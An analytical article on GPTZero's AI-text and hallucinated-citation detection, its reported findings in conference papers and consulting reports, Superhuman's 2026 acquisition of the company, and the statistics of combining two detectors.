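The program splits each reference into up to six parts: authors, title, journal or publisher, date, web address and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications). It sets aside references that nobody can check online, such as private letters. It then searches GPTZero's own database, outside bibliographic databases and the web, and compares the closest results with the reference, part by part.

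Telling whether two titles refer to the same book takes more than matching letters. The first Harry Potter novel has "Philosopher's Stone" in its British title and "Sorcerer's Stone" in its American one, so two titles that differ by one word can belong to the same book. Changing "Dragon" to "Golden" in "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" also changes only one word, but the new title would refer to a different book. GPTZero uses an LLM when simple matching is inconclusive.

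Fixed rules turn the comparison into a verdict. If the authors and title both match a real source, the program accepts that the source exists and reports a wrong year as a minor issue. If either the authors or the title fail to match, it calls the reference fake. It can also answer "unknown" or "unsure". Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, illustrate the difference between a mistyped reference and a made-up one:

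| Reference | Classification |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, "Deep learning", *Nature*, 2015 | Real |
| Y. LeCun, Y. Bengio and Geoff Hinton, "Deep leaning", *Nature*, 2015 | Flawed |
| Samuel LeCun Jackson, "Deep learning", *Science & Nature*, 2021 | Hallucinated |

GPTZero attributes errors to an LLM if people rarely make them, such as blending two papers or guessing a first name from an initial. It treats spelling mistakes and dead links as plausibly human. This is an inference, since a failed search for a matching source can't show who or what invented the reference. The rules are also slightly inconsistent, because the program calls a reference fake if it consists only of a dead link.

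In GPTZero's own test on 419 real references from published papers, the program flagged two as fake, or 0.5%. On 98 deliberately difficult references, it found 49 of the 52 fakes. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of references in a paper. If errors are independent and occur at the same two-in-419 rate, a paper with 50 genuine references has about a 21% chance of having at least one flagged as fake.

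An outside test produced much worse results. In *CiteAudit* (2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues ran GPTZero on references from real papers. It caught 338 of 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 correct ones. Different definitions may explain some of the misses, because the researchers can count a reference as fake for a wrong year or journal, which GPTZero treats as a minor error. Definitions don't explain the false alarms, but the test material might, since GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the same correct references but none of the 3,586 correct ones in the researchers' other test. Shi and colleagues were also presenting a rival checker, which had the best overall results in both tests.

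A false alarm about a reference is at least easier to correct than one about AI writing, because the author can produce the source.

### Papers at two AI conferences

In December 2025 GPTZero published a check of 300 papers under review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The program flagged 90 of them. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues then checked the flags by hand and confirmed at least one hallucinated citation in 50 papers (*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*). Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the problem.

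The company warned that some of these papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been published. Two of the 50 papers had that average, and 46 had averages of 5 or lower.

The sample also doesn't represent the whole conference well. If it were typical, more than 3,000 of ICLR's 19,525 submissions would have contained a hallucinated citation, but the organizers rejected only 779 for breaking any rule. Authors withdrew another 5,042, which could account for some of the gap. Esau and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 300 papers.

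Colin Raffel, an ICLR program chair, said the organizers were continuing to reject papers that broke the rules, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. Alex Cui of GPTZero said the company was working with the organizers to check all submissions. In the same article, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost warned that a tool with 99% accuracy would falsely flag 200 of 20,000 papers. If the tool instead wrongly flagged 0.5% of references, and each paper had 50 references, about 4,000 papers would receive a false flag.

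The organizers ran into this problem. In its account of the review process, ICLR describes an unnamed system that works much like GPTZero's, with "a significant false positive rate". For example, the system flagged references to foreign-language papers because the authors had translated the titles. At least three people therefore examined every paper with flagged references. The organizers rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations and allowed the authors to appeal.

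In January 2026 GPTZero reported on papers that NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had already accepted and presented. The company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and had a person verify each hallucinated citation it published. It listed 100 of them in 51 or 53 papers (it gives both numbers), about 1% of those scanned. One paper contained 13. Some citations were obviously fake, with authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname", while others attached invented authors to real titles.

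The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, as Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026). Authors might have given an LLM a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Something like this seems to have happened with at least one paper, AutoSciDACT, whose team said that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied the correct one, to a real paper with the same first author.

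The board's point is fair. GPTZero was promoting its own product, and it had checked the papers' references rather than their results. But readers can't check a claim against a cited source they can't find. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS policy makes hallucinated citations grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

Other fields have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a paper presenting another citation checker, cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of those papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

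### Consulting firms' reports

GPTZero's early investigations covered documents that others had already exposed. In August 2025 the researcher Chris Rudge identified errors in a report Deloitte had written for the Australian government. According to Fortune (2025), he had noticed a preposterous-sounding book supposedly by a law professor at Sydney University. GPTZero later counted 19 hallucinated citations among the report's 141. Deloitte corrected the report and said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations.

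By spring 2026 GPTZero was finding cases itself, using an automated search for public reports by large consulting firms. In May it published the first installment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, on an EY Canada report about fraud in loyalty programs. According to Raconteur, 16 of the report's 27 citations were to nonexistent sources and four more were doubtful. EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, Information Age reported. The firm also said it had not done the work for a client.

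EY cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same citation, word for word, in a blog post from six months earlier. An LLM may have invented it there, and EY's authors or their software may have copied it. A hallucinated reference therefore doesn't prove that the person who published it used an LLM.

The KPMG installment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, from June, is less clear-cut. Of the 45 citations in the firm's report on AI and customer service, GPTZero judged five accurate and 12 too vague to trace. The other 28 pointed to real sources but had altered titles or other wrong details, and GPTZero called 16 of those hallucinations. It expected defenders to call these formatting issues, but argued the mistakes were too consistent to be human.

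How well the sources support KPMG's claims matters more than how their titles are classified. GPTZero's staff compared the text with the 33 sources they could identify. Twelve supported it, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. One of the sources was a 2019 press release about a Japanese railway, which KPMG cited for the railway's use of AI agents even though the release doesn't mention AI. A program that only checked whether the source existed would have missed this error.

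The *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss railways and Transport for London disputed KPMG's claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. KPMG withdrew the report and promised to investigate. Going Concern quotes the firm as saying it expects staff to check AI output and verify sources.

GPTZero later reported similar problems at a fourth large firm, PwC, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. These cases show that prestigious firms publish made-up references, but not how often, because GPTZero was looking for bad reports and hasn't said how many good ones it scanned.

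### Replay and Authorship

Edward Tian described AI detection to Lichtenberg as a "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. He credited his Princeton writing teacher, the journalist John McPhee, with teaching him that writing is as much about revising drafts as producing the final text. A writing record preserves some of that revision process.

GPTZero's Replay and Grammarly's Authorship both let a teacher play back the log to see when the writer typed, deleted or pasted text. Authorship also sorts the finished text by source, such as typing, pasting or an AI tool. GPTZero also offers writing reports for Google Docs, according to the software directory uStack.

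If a log shows that a student typed 1,500 words over three evenings, deleted 400 of them and moved two paragraphs, that is good evidence that the student worked on the essay, and it is much harder to explain away than a detector's score. A single paste of 1,100 words shows only that the text came from somewhere else, which could be a chatbot or the student's own notes.

Honest students can look suspicious if they work outside the tool. One who drafts by hand and then types up the essay will produce a log with steady typing and few changes, much like that of someone copying a chatbot's answer from a phone. A cheat who knows this can add pauses and deletions. The log is therefore most convincing when it agrees with other evidence, such as notes or a conversation about the essay.

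Superhuman promised that its tools and GPTZero's would together tell "the full story" of how someone created a text, but a log covers only what happens in the document. If a student got the whole argument from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence personally, the log would show no sign of the chatbot's help.

The log also reduces the writer's privacy, because it contains abandoned sentences, embarrassing mistakes and the hours they worked. A student who is falsely accused may be glad to have it. But if a school demands a log for every assignment, students must let the school monitor their writing, and anyone who forgot to turn on the recording may look guilty.

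### AI Vision

In February 2026, GPTZero launched AI Vision, which scans the text in a user's feed as they browse and highlights posts it classifies as AI-generated. Superhuman said AI Vision already worked on the largest platforms for social media, email, publishing and reviews.

Posts are harder to classify than essays because they are short. Suppose each word of an AI-written text raises the odds of AI authorship by 2%. The odds then grow about 380-fold over 300 words, but only by about half over 20. The real gain is smaller because words don't provide independent evidence, but longer texts still provide more evidence than short ones. Many posts also consist of stock phrases, such as congratulations on a new job, that a person and an LLM would write in the same way.

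Superhuman's announcement gives no false-positive rate for AI Vision, but if it wrongly highlighted 1% of human-written posts, someone who scrolls past 200 of them a day would see two false labels a day, or about 730 a year. Unlike a student, a post's author may never learn about the label and so can't dispute it. Readers may also assume that a post without a highlight is human-written, which is least safe for very short posts.

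### How much of the internet is AI-written

Superhuman cited several figures to argue that people need these tools. The best known, from the search marketing firm Graphite, is that half of new articles online are AI-generated.

Graphite's first study sampled 65,000 English-language articles and lists published between January 2020 and May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Graphite ran them through Surfer's AI detector and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed at least half of its text to AI, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. A later study of 55,400 pages also found that about half of new articles were mainly AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

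Detector errors probably don't change the result much. Graphite reported a false-positive rate of 4.2%, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. If the detector labels 50% of articles as AI and catches every AI article, the true share is about 48%. If it catches only 90%, the true share is about 53%. The cut-off could matter more, because an article that is 45% AI counts as human and one that is 55% AI counts as AI.

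GPTZero said the 50% figure came from research it had "conducted with Graphite", so a company that sells AI detection helped produce it. GPTZero also applied the figure to all "content on the internet", and Superhuman's blog made a similar claim, but Graphite counted only new articles. If a website had 1,000 old articles by people and added 100 new ones, half of them by AI, AI would have written 50% of the new articles but less than 5% of all the articles on the site.

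Readers also don't see all articles equally often. Graphite, again relying on a detector, found that people wrote 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search. Superhuman used this as evidence that human writing becomes more valuable as AI text spreads. But it also means that people who find articles through Google see much less AI writing than the 50% figure suggests, which weakens the case that they need a detector.

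GPTZero also runs IsTheInternetAI.com, a website that tracks AI content across the internet. On 24 June 2026, the day after Superhuman announced the deal, the site showed an AI share of 16%, according to BetaKit's report on the acquisition. That figure could be consistent with Graphite's 50% if the tracker counts a wider range of content. Superhuman left the 16% out of its press release but included the tracker's forecast that "at this rate" the internet would be 100% AI in five years.

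The forecast assumes that the share will keep rising at the same rate. Starting from 16%, it would have to gain about 17 percentage points a year and would pass 100% in the sixth year, which is impossible. Even reaching 100% would mean that nobody wrote anything online and that everything people had written before was gone or too little to count.

Graphite's figures show how badly this method can fail. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35.9% of new articles were AI-generated. At that rate, the share would have reached 100% by autumn 2025. Instead, it was 48% after two years and has stayed around half since early 2025. An earlier forecast was also too high. In 2022, Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

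## June 2026: the agreement, the price and the stated reasons

In 2025 the GPTZero team got to know Alex Shevchenko, a co-founder of Grammarly who now leads product work at Superhuman. GPTZero said in its announcement that the two sides bonded over how their companies had grown, through people trying the product and recommending it rather than through a large sales force. Shevchenko introduced the team to Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive. It isn't clear when they began discussing a sale, or whether GPTZero had other offers.

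The companies announced the deal on Tuesday, 23 June 2026. Superhuman told the press that it had "agreed to acquire" GPTZero, and GPTZero wrote in its headline that it "plans to join" Superhuman. Some reporters described the acquisition as already complete. Washenko wrote the same day that Superhuman "has acquired" GPTZero, and BetaKit's Alex Riehl used the same words a day later.

In an acquisition, the companies usually sign an agreement first, and ownership passes later, at the closing, once they have met conditions such as shareholder approval. Until then they remain separate companies, and the deal can still fail. Superhuman's wording in June fits a signed agreement that had not yet closed. By 2 October Lichtenberg was calling Superhuman GPTZero's "new parent company", so the deal had probably closed by then, though he gives no date.

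GPTZero's 30 employees were to move to Superhuman along with founders Edward Tian and Alex Cui. Superhuman has roughly 1,500 people, a figure Riehl takes from LinkedIn. Tian and Cui now lead a combined "authenticity" team at Superhuman, according to Lichtenberg. Cui remains GPTZero's chief technology officer and is also a director of engineering at Superhuman.

### What the companies promised

GPTZero told its users that nothing would change for them. It said it would keep improving the same products, including the detector, Hallucination Check and Replay, with more money to do so. Subscribers would also get better connections to other software, such as email programs and the systems schools use to collect assignments and employers use to sort job applications.

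GPTZero promised teachers and students new material over the summer to help with teaching, grading and designing assignments. Superhuman said that education would "remain a priority" and that GPTZero would "soon" be available in Superhuman Go.

Most of these promises are too vague to break, and only the summer material has anything like a deadline. Superhuman also wrote that GPTZero "is available as a standalone product today", which doesn't commit the company to keeping it that way. In their announcements, neither company made any commitment about GPTZero's prices, its free version or the documents that users submit, all of which would matter to a school deciding whether to renew a contract.

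### What Superhuman may have paid

The companies did not disclose the price. According to public figures, GPTZero had 19 million registered users, $30 million in annual recurring revenue and $13.5 million in total funding. The Next Web also cited a valuation of more than $88 million from PitchBook, which collects data on private companies.

That valuation is only about 2.9 times GPTZero's revenue, which looks low for a profitable company that was growing fast. A likely explanation is that the valuation is old. If it dates from GPTZero's last known funding round, in June 2024, investors were valuing a much smaller business. Sacra's *$16M/year Norton AntiVirus for AI text* estimates GPTZero's revenue at two later dates:

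| Date | Annual recurring revenue | $88 million as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6.8 million | 12.9 |
| April 2025 | $16 million | 5.5 |
| June 2026 | $30 million | 2.9 |

Revenue more than quadrupled in 18 months, so a valuation from the start of that period is of little use for estimating a fair price at the end.

The better clue comes from Lichtenberg, whose unnamed source said the deal represented at least a tenfold return on the $13.5 million that GPTZero had raised. On the simplest reading, Superhuman paid at least $135 million for the whole company, or 4.5 times its revenue. But a return normally compares what investors get back with what they put in, and GPTZero's investors presumably shared ownership with its founders and employees. If the investors' share alone was worth $135 million, the whole company was worth more.

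The size of the investors' gain depends on their stakes, which aren't public. Suppose the 2023 investors, who put in $3.5 million, owned 16% of GPTZero at the time of the sale, and the 2024 investors, who put in $10 million, owned 20%. If the price was $375 million, their combined 36% would be worth $135 million, ten times what they invested. The 2023 investors would get back about 17 times their money, but the 2024 investors only 7.5 times. For both groups to get back at least ten times their money, the price would have to be at least $500 million.

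| Meaning of "at least a 10x return" | Lowest possible price | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The price was ten times the money raised | $135 million | 4.5 |
| Investors as a group got ten times their money | $375 million | 12.5 |
| Every investor got at least ten times their money | $500 million | 16.7 |

The last two rows use invented stakes. The figures in all three rows are minimums because the source said "at least". The source may also have had a reason to make the deal sound successful.

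Even an exact price might not match what GPTZero's owners received, depending on how Superhuman paid. Companies often pay partly in their own shares, and investors last valued Superhuman, then called Grammarly, at $13 billion in 2021. If GPTZero's owners accepted $135 million in shares at that valuation, and Superhuman is now worth half as much, they received about $68 million. Buyers also often hold back part of the price until the founders have stayed for a few years or the product has met a sales target. It isn't known whether Superhuman did either.

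Superhuman Mail is the obvious comparison, since it had about the same revenue as GPTZero, $35 million, when Grammarly bought it in 2025. Investors had valued the email app's maker at $825 million, about 24 times that revenue, and the same multiple would value GPTZero at more than $700 million. But that valuation dated from 2021, when investors were paying far more for software companies, and Grammarly didn't disclose what it paid for the app either. If Lichtenberg's source is right, $135 million is a reasonable minimum for GPTZero's price, but no public information establishes a maximum.

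### Reach and the "trampoline"

In The Next Web's view, the main reason for the deal was reach, and the numbers support this. Superhuman claims 40 million daily users, while GPTZero's 19 million are registered accounts, including those of people who signed up and never came back. Few account holders pay. At $15 a month, the price Sacra listed for GPTZero's cheapest monthly plan, fewer than 170,000 year-round subscriptions would bring in the whole $30 million. That is less than 1% of the accounts, and some of the money comes from institutions.

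A detector on its own website helps only if a reader becomes suspicious, opens the site and pastes in the text. Superhuman's software already runs in the browser or the inbox. Tian said that joining the company would put GPTZero's tools in front of people at the moment they need them, "not as a separate step".

GPTZero gave email as its main example. Users had long asked it to check messages in their inboxes, but it lacked the reach to offer this widely. Superhuman has millions of email users across Grammarly and Superhuman Mail. A year earlier, Mehrotra had made a similar case for buying the email app, calling email "foundational to any productivity suite", according to Entrepreneur.

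But email is difficult for detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) excluded web pages with less than 500 characters of text, or about 80 English words, because current detectors are unreliable on very short passages. Many emails are shorter than that. Even above this limit, Binoculars, one of the two detectors used in the study, wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest English pages and 1.3% of the longest. GPTZero's detector works differently and may do better, but reliable results on essays don't guarantee reliable results on short emails.

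Mehrotra calls his approach to acquisitions the "trampoline". The idea is that a large company helps a small one grow faster than it could alone, instead of absorbing it. GPTZero said the idea excited its team immediately. Whether it works will be hard to judge, because GPTZero's revenue had already nearly doubled in the 14 months before the deal, based on Sacra's estimate and Tian's later figure.

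### Customers beyond schools

Both companies want to sell AI detection to customers beyond schools. Superhuman said there is demand in recruiting, publishing, and legal and compliance work, and Education Awards lists employers and professional services firms among GPTZero's existing users. Education provides about a third of Grammarly's revenue, which gives the company a business reason to seek customers in other fields. Superhuman also described Grammarly's own AI detector as one of its fastest-growing products.

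Isley and colleagues, who also measured GPTZero's false positives, studied admissions to a graduate public policy program that used no detection software. They found that 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written, although the program prohibited this. When five admissions staff rated essays for signs of AI, they did better than chance but much worse than commercial detectors. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. People who read applications are evidently making these judgments already and often getting them wrong, and recruiters who read cover letters are in much the same position.

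Other customers may care more about whether a text is true than who wrote it. A law firm that files a document with an invented citation has a problem even if a person invented it, so Hallucination Check is more useful to such a firm than a detector. When Superhuman announced the deal, it already had a detector, a plagiarism checker and a writing record, but it listed no product of its own comparable to Hallucination Check.

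Superhuman argues more broadly that human writing will become more valuable as AI writing becomes common, as happened with organic food and handmade goods after industrialization. This is a reasonable guess about demand, but it leaves out how buyers know what they are getting. Inspectors certify organic food by visiting the farm and checking how the farmer grew it, and seldom by examining the food itself. A record of how someone wrote a text is a little like that inspection, while a detector examines only the finished text.

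Superhuman's claim that half of the internet is AI-generated overstates the change so far. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages of all kinds and ages, corrected for detector errors, and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was growing by about eight percentage points a year, so Superhuman may be right about the direction.

### Are two detectors better than one?

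Superhuman already had a detector that it advertised as the best on the RAID benchmark. It justified buying another by saying that "two AI detectors are better than one", because each was trained on different data and picks up different signals. Whether this is true depends on what happens when the two disagree.

Suppose that each detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. One option is to flag a text when either detector does. Both miss an AI text 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so recall rises to 99%. But both correctly clear a human text only 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so the false-positive rate almost doubles, to 1.99%.

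The alternative is to flag a text only when both detectors do. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. For a batch of 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, the results would be:

| Rule | AI essays flagged, of 100 | Human essays flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90 | 9 |
| Either detector | 99 | 18 |
| Both detectors | 81 | 0.09, or one in every 11 such batches |

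Superhuman promised "a more complete and reliable picture", but neither way of combining the two results makes it both more complete and more reliable. Flagging text on either result catches more AI text but accuses more innocent writers, while requiring both catches less and accuses fewer. A university that might suspend a student should clearly require both, but a publisher that only wants to know which submissions to read more closely could reasonably act on either.

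If users were shown both scores and left to decide, a split result wouldn't help them. In the same batch, 18 AI essays and 18 human ones would be flagged by exactly one detector, so an essay with a split result would be equally likely to be either. Some people also run a text through several free detectors and believe the worst result. With five independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, this raises the false-positive rate to 4.9%.

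### When detectors make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes independent errors, but real detectors may find the same texts difficult. If two detectors always agreed, the second would add nothing. Between these extremes, the share of texts that both flag is

p² + φp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each flags alone, and φ is the correlation between their decisions. It is 0 for independent detectors and 1 for identical ones. The formula applies separately to AI texts, where p is the recall, and to human texts, where p is the false-positive rate. With the same two detectors as before, it gives:

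| Correlation | Either flags: recall / false positives | Both flag: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% / 1.99% | 81.0% / 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% / 1.89% | 81.9% / 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% / 1.69% | 83.7% / 0.31% |
| 1 | 90.0% / 1.00% | 90.0% / 1.00% |

False positives are by far the more sensitive to correlation between the detectors' errors. With a correlation of just 0.1, requiring both detectors to flag a text gives a false-positive rate 11 times as high as it would be if their errors were independent, though still much lower than the 1% for a single detector.

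Visokay and colleagues measured how often two very different detectors, Binoculars and a free Pangram model trained on labeled examples, wrongly flagged the same pages. They ran both detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost any flag would have been a mistake. Both flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so the correlation was practically zero. This may be partly luck, because Pangram's detector made the most mistakes on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, which could hide some overlap among pages of similar length. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to require two flags before accusing a writer.

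The same two programs overlapped more on AI text, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.48 in three tests. Pangram's free and commercial detectors reached 0.56 in one of those tests. The researchers left the commercial product out of their main estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice. Superhuman's two detectors, GPTZero's and Grammarly's, come from separate developers, which should limit this overlap, but one team now leads work on both. If that team trains them on the same data, their errors are likely to become more alike.

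GPTZero also seems to miss much of the same AI text as Pangram. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran both on 105 articles from websites known for publishing AI text. GPTZero labeled 73 as AI and Pangram 72, and they disagreed about 19, so both labeled 23 articles human. If AI wrote all 105, independent errors would have produced only about 10 articles that both missed, and the correlation between their errors is nearly 0.6. Flagging an article when either detector labels it AI would then catch 78% of the articles, compared with about 70% for GPTZero alone. But the researchers couldn't confirm who wrote the articles. If people wrote some of the 23, the detectors were right about those and the overlap in their errors is smaller.

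A good humanizer can get the same text past both GPTZero and Pangram. In the test by Karr and colleagues, each detector caught so few of the abstracts rewritten by Undetectable AI that the two combined would have caught at most 7%.

### Experiments with combined detectors

Research on images shows the same trade-off. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested three detectors on 4,000 images. When a flag from any one detector was enough, the false-positive rate was 20.7%. Requiring two to agree cut it to 1.7%, and requiring all three cut it to zero. In a smaller test, the two detectors that differed most had no false positives in common, but only 15 of 200 AI images were flagged by both, a recall of 7.5%.

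Developers can also merge the scores of several text detectors instead of counting flags. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) reports that merging scores cut false positives on human scientific articles by 35%. That is useful but far short of the 99% cut in the idealized calculation, and the combined program still flagged 5.8% of the articles. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) reports that the combination that ranks texts best overall isn't always the best when a user will accept very few false positives, so Superhuman would have to choose its method for a particular use.

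The two detectors in this deal are also less evenly matched than those in the example. In GPTZero's own comparison on text from recent LLMs, GPTZero had a recall of 99.6% and Grammarly 76.5%, each with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If their errors are independent, flagging a text when either detector flags it would raise recall to 99.9% and double the false positives. GPTZero caught 91.8% of humanized text and Grammarly 11.2%, so the same rule would raise recall there only to 92.7%. Flagging a text only when both detectors flag it would lower recall on ordinary AI text to about 76%, but with almost no false positives.

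Checking with a second detector looks even less useful if GPTZero's claims for its newest version are right. In November 2026 GPTZero said that version wrongly flags fewer than one in 50,000 essay-length human texts. At that rate, also acting on flags from a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 human texts would multiply false accusations by about 50.

The RAID results are more favorable to Superhuman's argument, because Grammarly's detector did better than GPTZero's. RAID's LLMs are old, so pairing the two detectors would help most with older AI text, such as articles online since 2023.

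## The objection that one company sells both AI writing and its detection

The main criticism of the deal appeared within a day of the announcement. The Next Web wrote that Superhuman "sits on both sides of the trade", because Grammarly can generate text, reword it to sound human and check it for signs of AI. It compared this to selling the poison and the antidote together. The French technology site Begeek made a milder version of the point in *GPTZero rejoint Superhuman pour renforcer la détection de contenus IA* (2026). It found the purchase technically sensible but thought Superhuman had a credibility problem, partly because of Expert Review, the withdrawn feature that gave AI feedback under real writers' names.

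GPTZero had once used the same argument against its future owner. When it launched its writing records in September 2024, GPTZero contrasted itself with detectors from "companies that profit off AI usage, like OpenAI and Grammarly". Edward Tian added that businesses that gain from generating AI content have less incentive to invest in detecting it. The statement was marketing, but it could still be right. Twenty-one months later, GPTZero agreed to join Grammarly, by then renamed Superhuman.

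Superhuman replies that its tools serve both readers who want to know where a text came from and writers who want to use AI responsibly. According to Lichtenberg, GPTZero's founders aren't really against writing with AI. A manager who drafts routine emails with AI and also reads job applications could easily want both products. But this doesn't show that Superhuman will judge its own writing tools fairly.

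### What Grammarly's humanizer does

Grammarly's *Free AI Humanizer* describes the Humanizer as a tool that rewrites stiff or repetitive phrasing in text pasted from ChatGPT, Claude or another LLM, without changing the meaning. The tool works in six languages and offers four preset voices. It can also imitate the user's own style from a writing sample of at least 200 words. The basic version is free, and the full one requires a Pro subscription.

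Grammarly markets the Humanizer to students, among others. It suggests they use it to refine AI-assisted essays and assignments, and reminds them to cite AI and follow their school's policies. Universities that subscribe may be offering the tool without having chosen to. According to Grammarly's *Humanizer user guide*, education accounts have access to it in Grammarly's document editor, where AI agents are on unless an administrator restricts them.

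The company says the Humanizer "is not intended to bypass AI detectors", and that using such a tool to disguise AI use may be cheating. But on the same page, it offers to show users why a detector flagged their writing and to suggest rewrites, so they can "submit your work with confidence and ease". These rewrites can help an honest writer who was wrongly flagged, but they can also help hide that ChatGPT wrote an essay, and Grammarly usually can't know which kind of user it is helping.

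Grammarly warns on a help page that its own detector will probably flag the Humanizer's rewrites because they come from the company's LLM. This is to Grammarly's credit, since it could have promised customers that the text would pass, but on the same page it tells users how to avoid the flag. The page gives no detection rate, and Grammarly's detector missed most humanized text in GPTZero's test. When they announced the deal, neither Superhuman nor GPTZero said how well GPTZero's detector recognizes the Humanizer's output.

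### Which way the incentives point

Some of Grammarly's tools help students with the same assignments that teachers check with GPTZero. The University at Buffalo has warned its faculty about a Grammarly tool that searches an instructor's public profiles, such as LinkedIn and Google Scholar, and suggests changes to make a student's work more appealing to that instructor.

Through Grammarly, Superhuman also earns money from students' fear of detectors. A Grammarly post updated in January 2026 presents the company's AI Rewriter as a remedy for the anxiety that false accusations cause. The tool, which requires a paid Pro account, shows students which phrases a detector is likely to flag and suggests changes. GPTZero, which Superhuman is buying, is one of the best-known causes of that anxiety.

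These interests conflict. A strict detector gives writers a reason to pay for rewriting tools and writing records, but it could also drive them away from Grammarly, which has far more revenue to lose. Grammarly's annual revenue is about $700 million and GPTZero's is about $30 million, so if GPTZero's verdicts on Grammarly-edited text cost Grammarly 5% of its revenue, the $35 million loss would exceed GPTZero's entire revenue. On these figures, Superhuman would profit most from a detector that was strict with everyone except Grammarly's users.

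This is conjecture based on financial incentives. There is no public evidence that Superhuman has weakened GPTZero or plans to. Teachers also pay GPTZero to find AI writing, and many would stop paying if it missed essays they could tell an LLM had written.

### A student accused after using Grammarly

In October 2023, Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, handed in a two-page paper for a criminal justice course. Her professor gave it a zero because Turnitin's detector had flagged it. Stevens said she had written the paper herself and used only Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar corrections, according to EdSurge's *Can Using a Grammar Checker Set Off AI-Detection Software?* (2024).

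She asked for a hearing, which went against her. The university put her on probation for plagiarism with AI and for using an outside source without the professor's permission, The Dahlonega Nugget reported. She also lost her chance to regain a scholarship worth about $4,000 and had to pay $105 for a seminar on cheating.

Stevens told her story on TikTok, where more than 5.5 million people watched her warn students to uninstall Grammarly before submitting work to Turnitin. According to Fast Company, which republished EdSurge's report, the university then emailed all its students to say that Turnitin could flag text from tools such as Grammarly. It also removed Grammarly from a list of recommended resources, but later restored it. Grammarly donated $4,000 to her fundraiser the day after the hearing and hired her to make three promotional videos.

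It isn't clear that Grammarly caused the flag. Stevens didn't publish the paper because she feared other students would copy it, and the university declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law. Turnitin said traditional grammar checkers did not set off its detector in internal tests. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at the University of California San Diego, doubted that a spelling and grammar checker alone could lead to an accusation. If one had, she said, the real problem would be a process that lets one teacher give a zero based on a tool's result.

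Copyleaks, a rival detection company, distinguishes between Grammarly's features. Its *Grammarly and AI Detection*, based on 1,000 human-written essays, warns that a detector may well flag text that Grammarly's generative option has rewritten, because the new text is AI writing. Students may not notice when they start using that option. Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told EdSurge that students log in one day and find new choices whose implications they may not understand.

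The case does show that a detector can hurt Grammarly's business even if the software did nothing wrong. It also prompted the company to criticize detectors in general. Jenny Maxwell, its head of education, called AI detection as a whole "faulty", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *UNG student on academic probation for alleged AI-use partners with Grammarly*. She told EdSurge that a detector that is right 98% of the time would falsely accuse 1,000 students at a university that collects 50,000 papers a year. (Her figure assumes one paper per student and no AI-written papers.)

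Grammarly announced its own detector in August 2024, according to Barlow's *Grammarly AI Review*, an article on GPTZero's website. Around the same time, Grammarly was promoting Authorship, its tool for recording how a document was written, as an alternative to "imperfect AI detection tools". By June 2026, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, was calling GPTZero "the most trusted AI detector".

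These positions are compatible, since detectors have improved a great deal and Grammarly still warns users not to treat a score as objective truth. But the company emphasized the weaknesses of detectors when detectors threatened its product, and their strengths when it had a detector to sell. This is evidence that commercial interests affect its public statements, though it doesn't show that they affect how its detectors work.

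### Who decides what counts as AI writing

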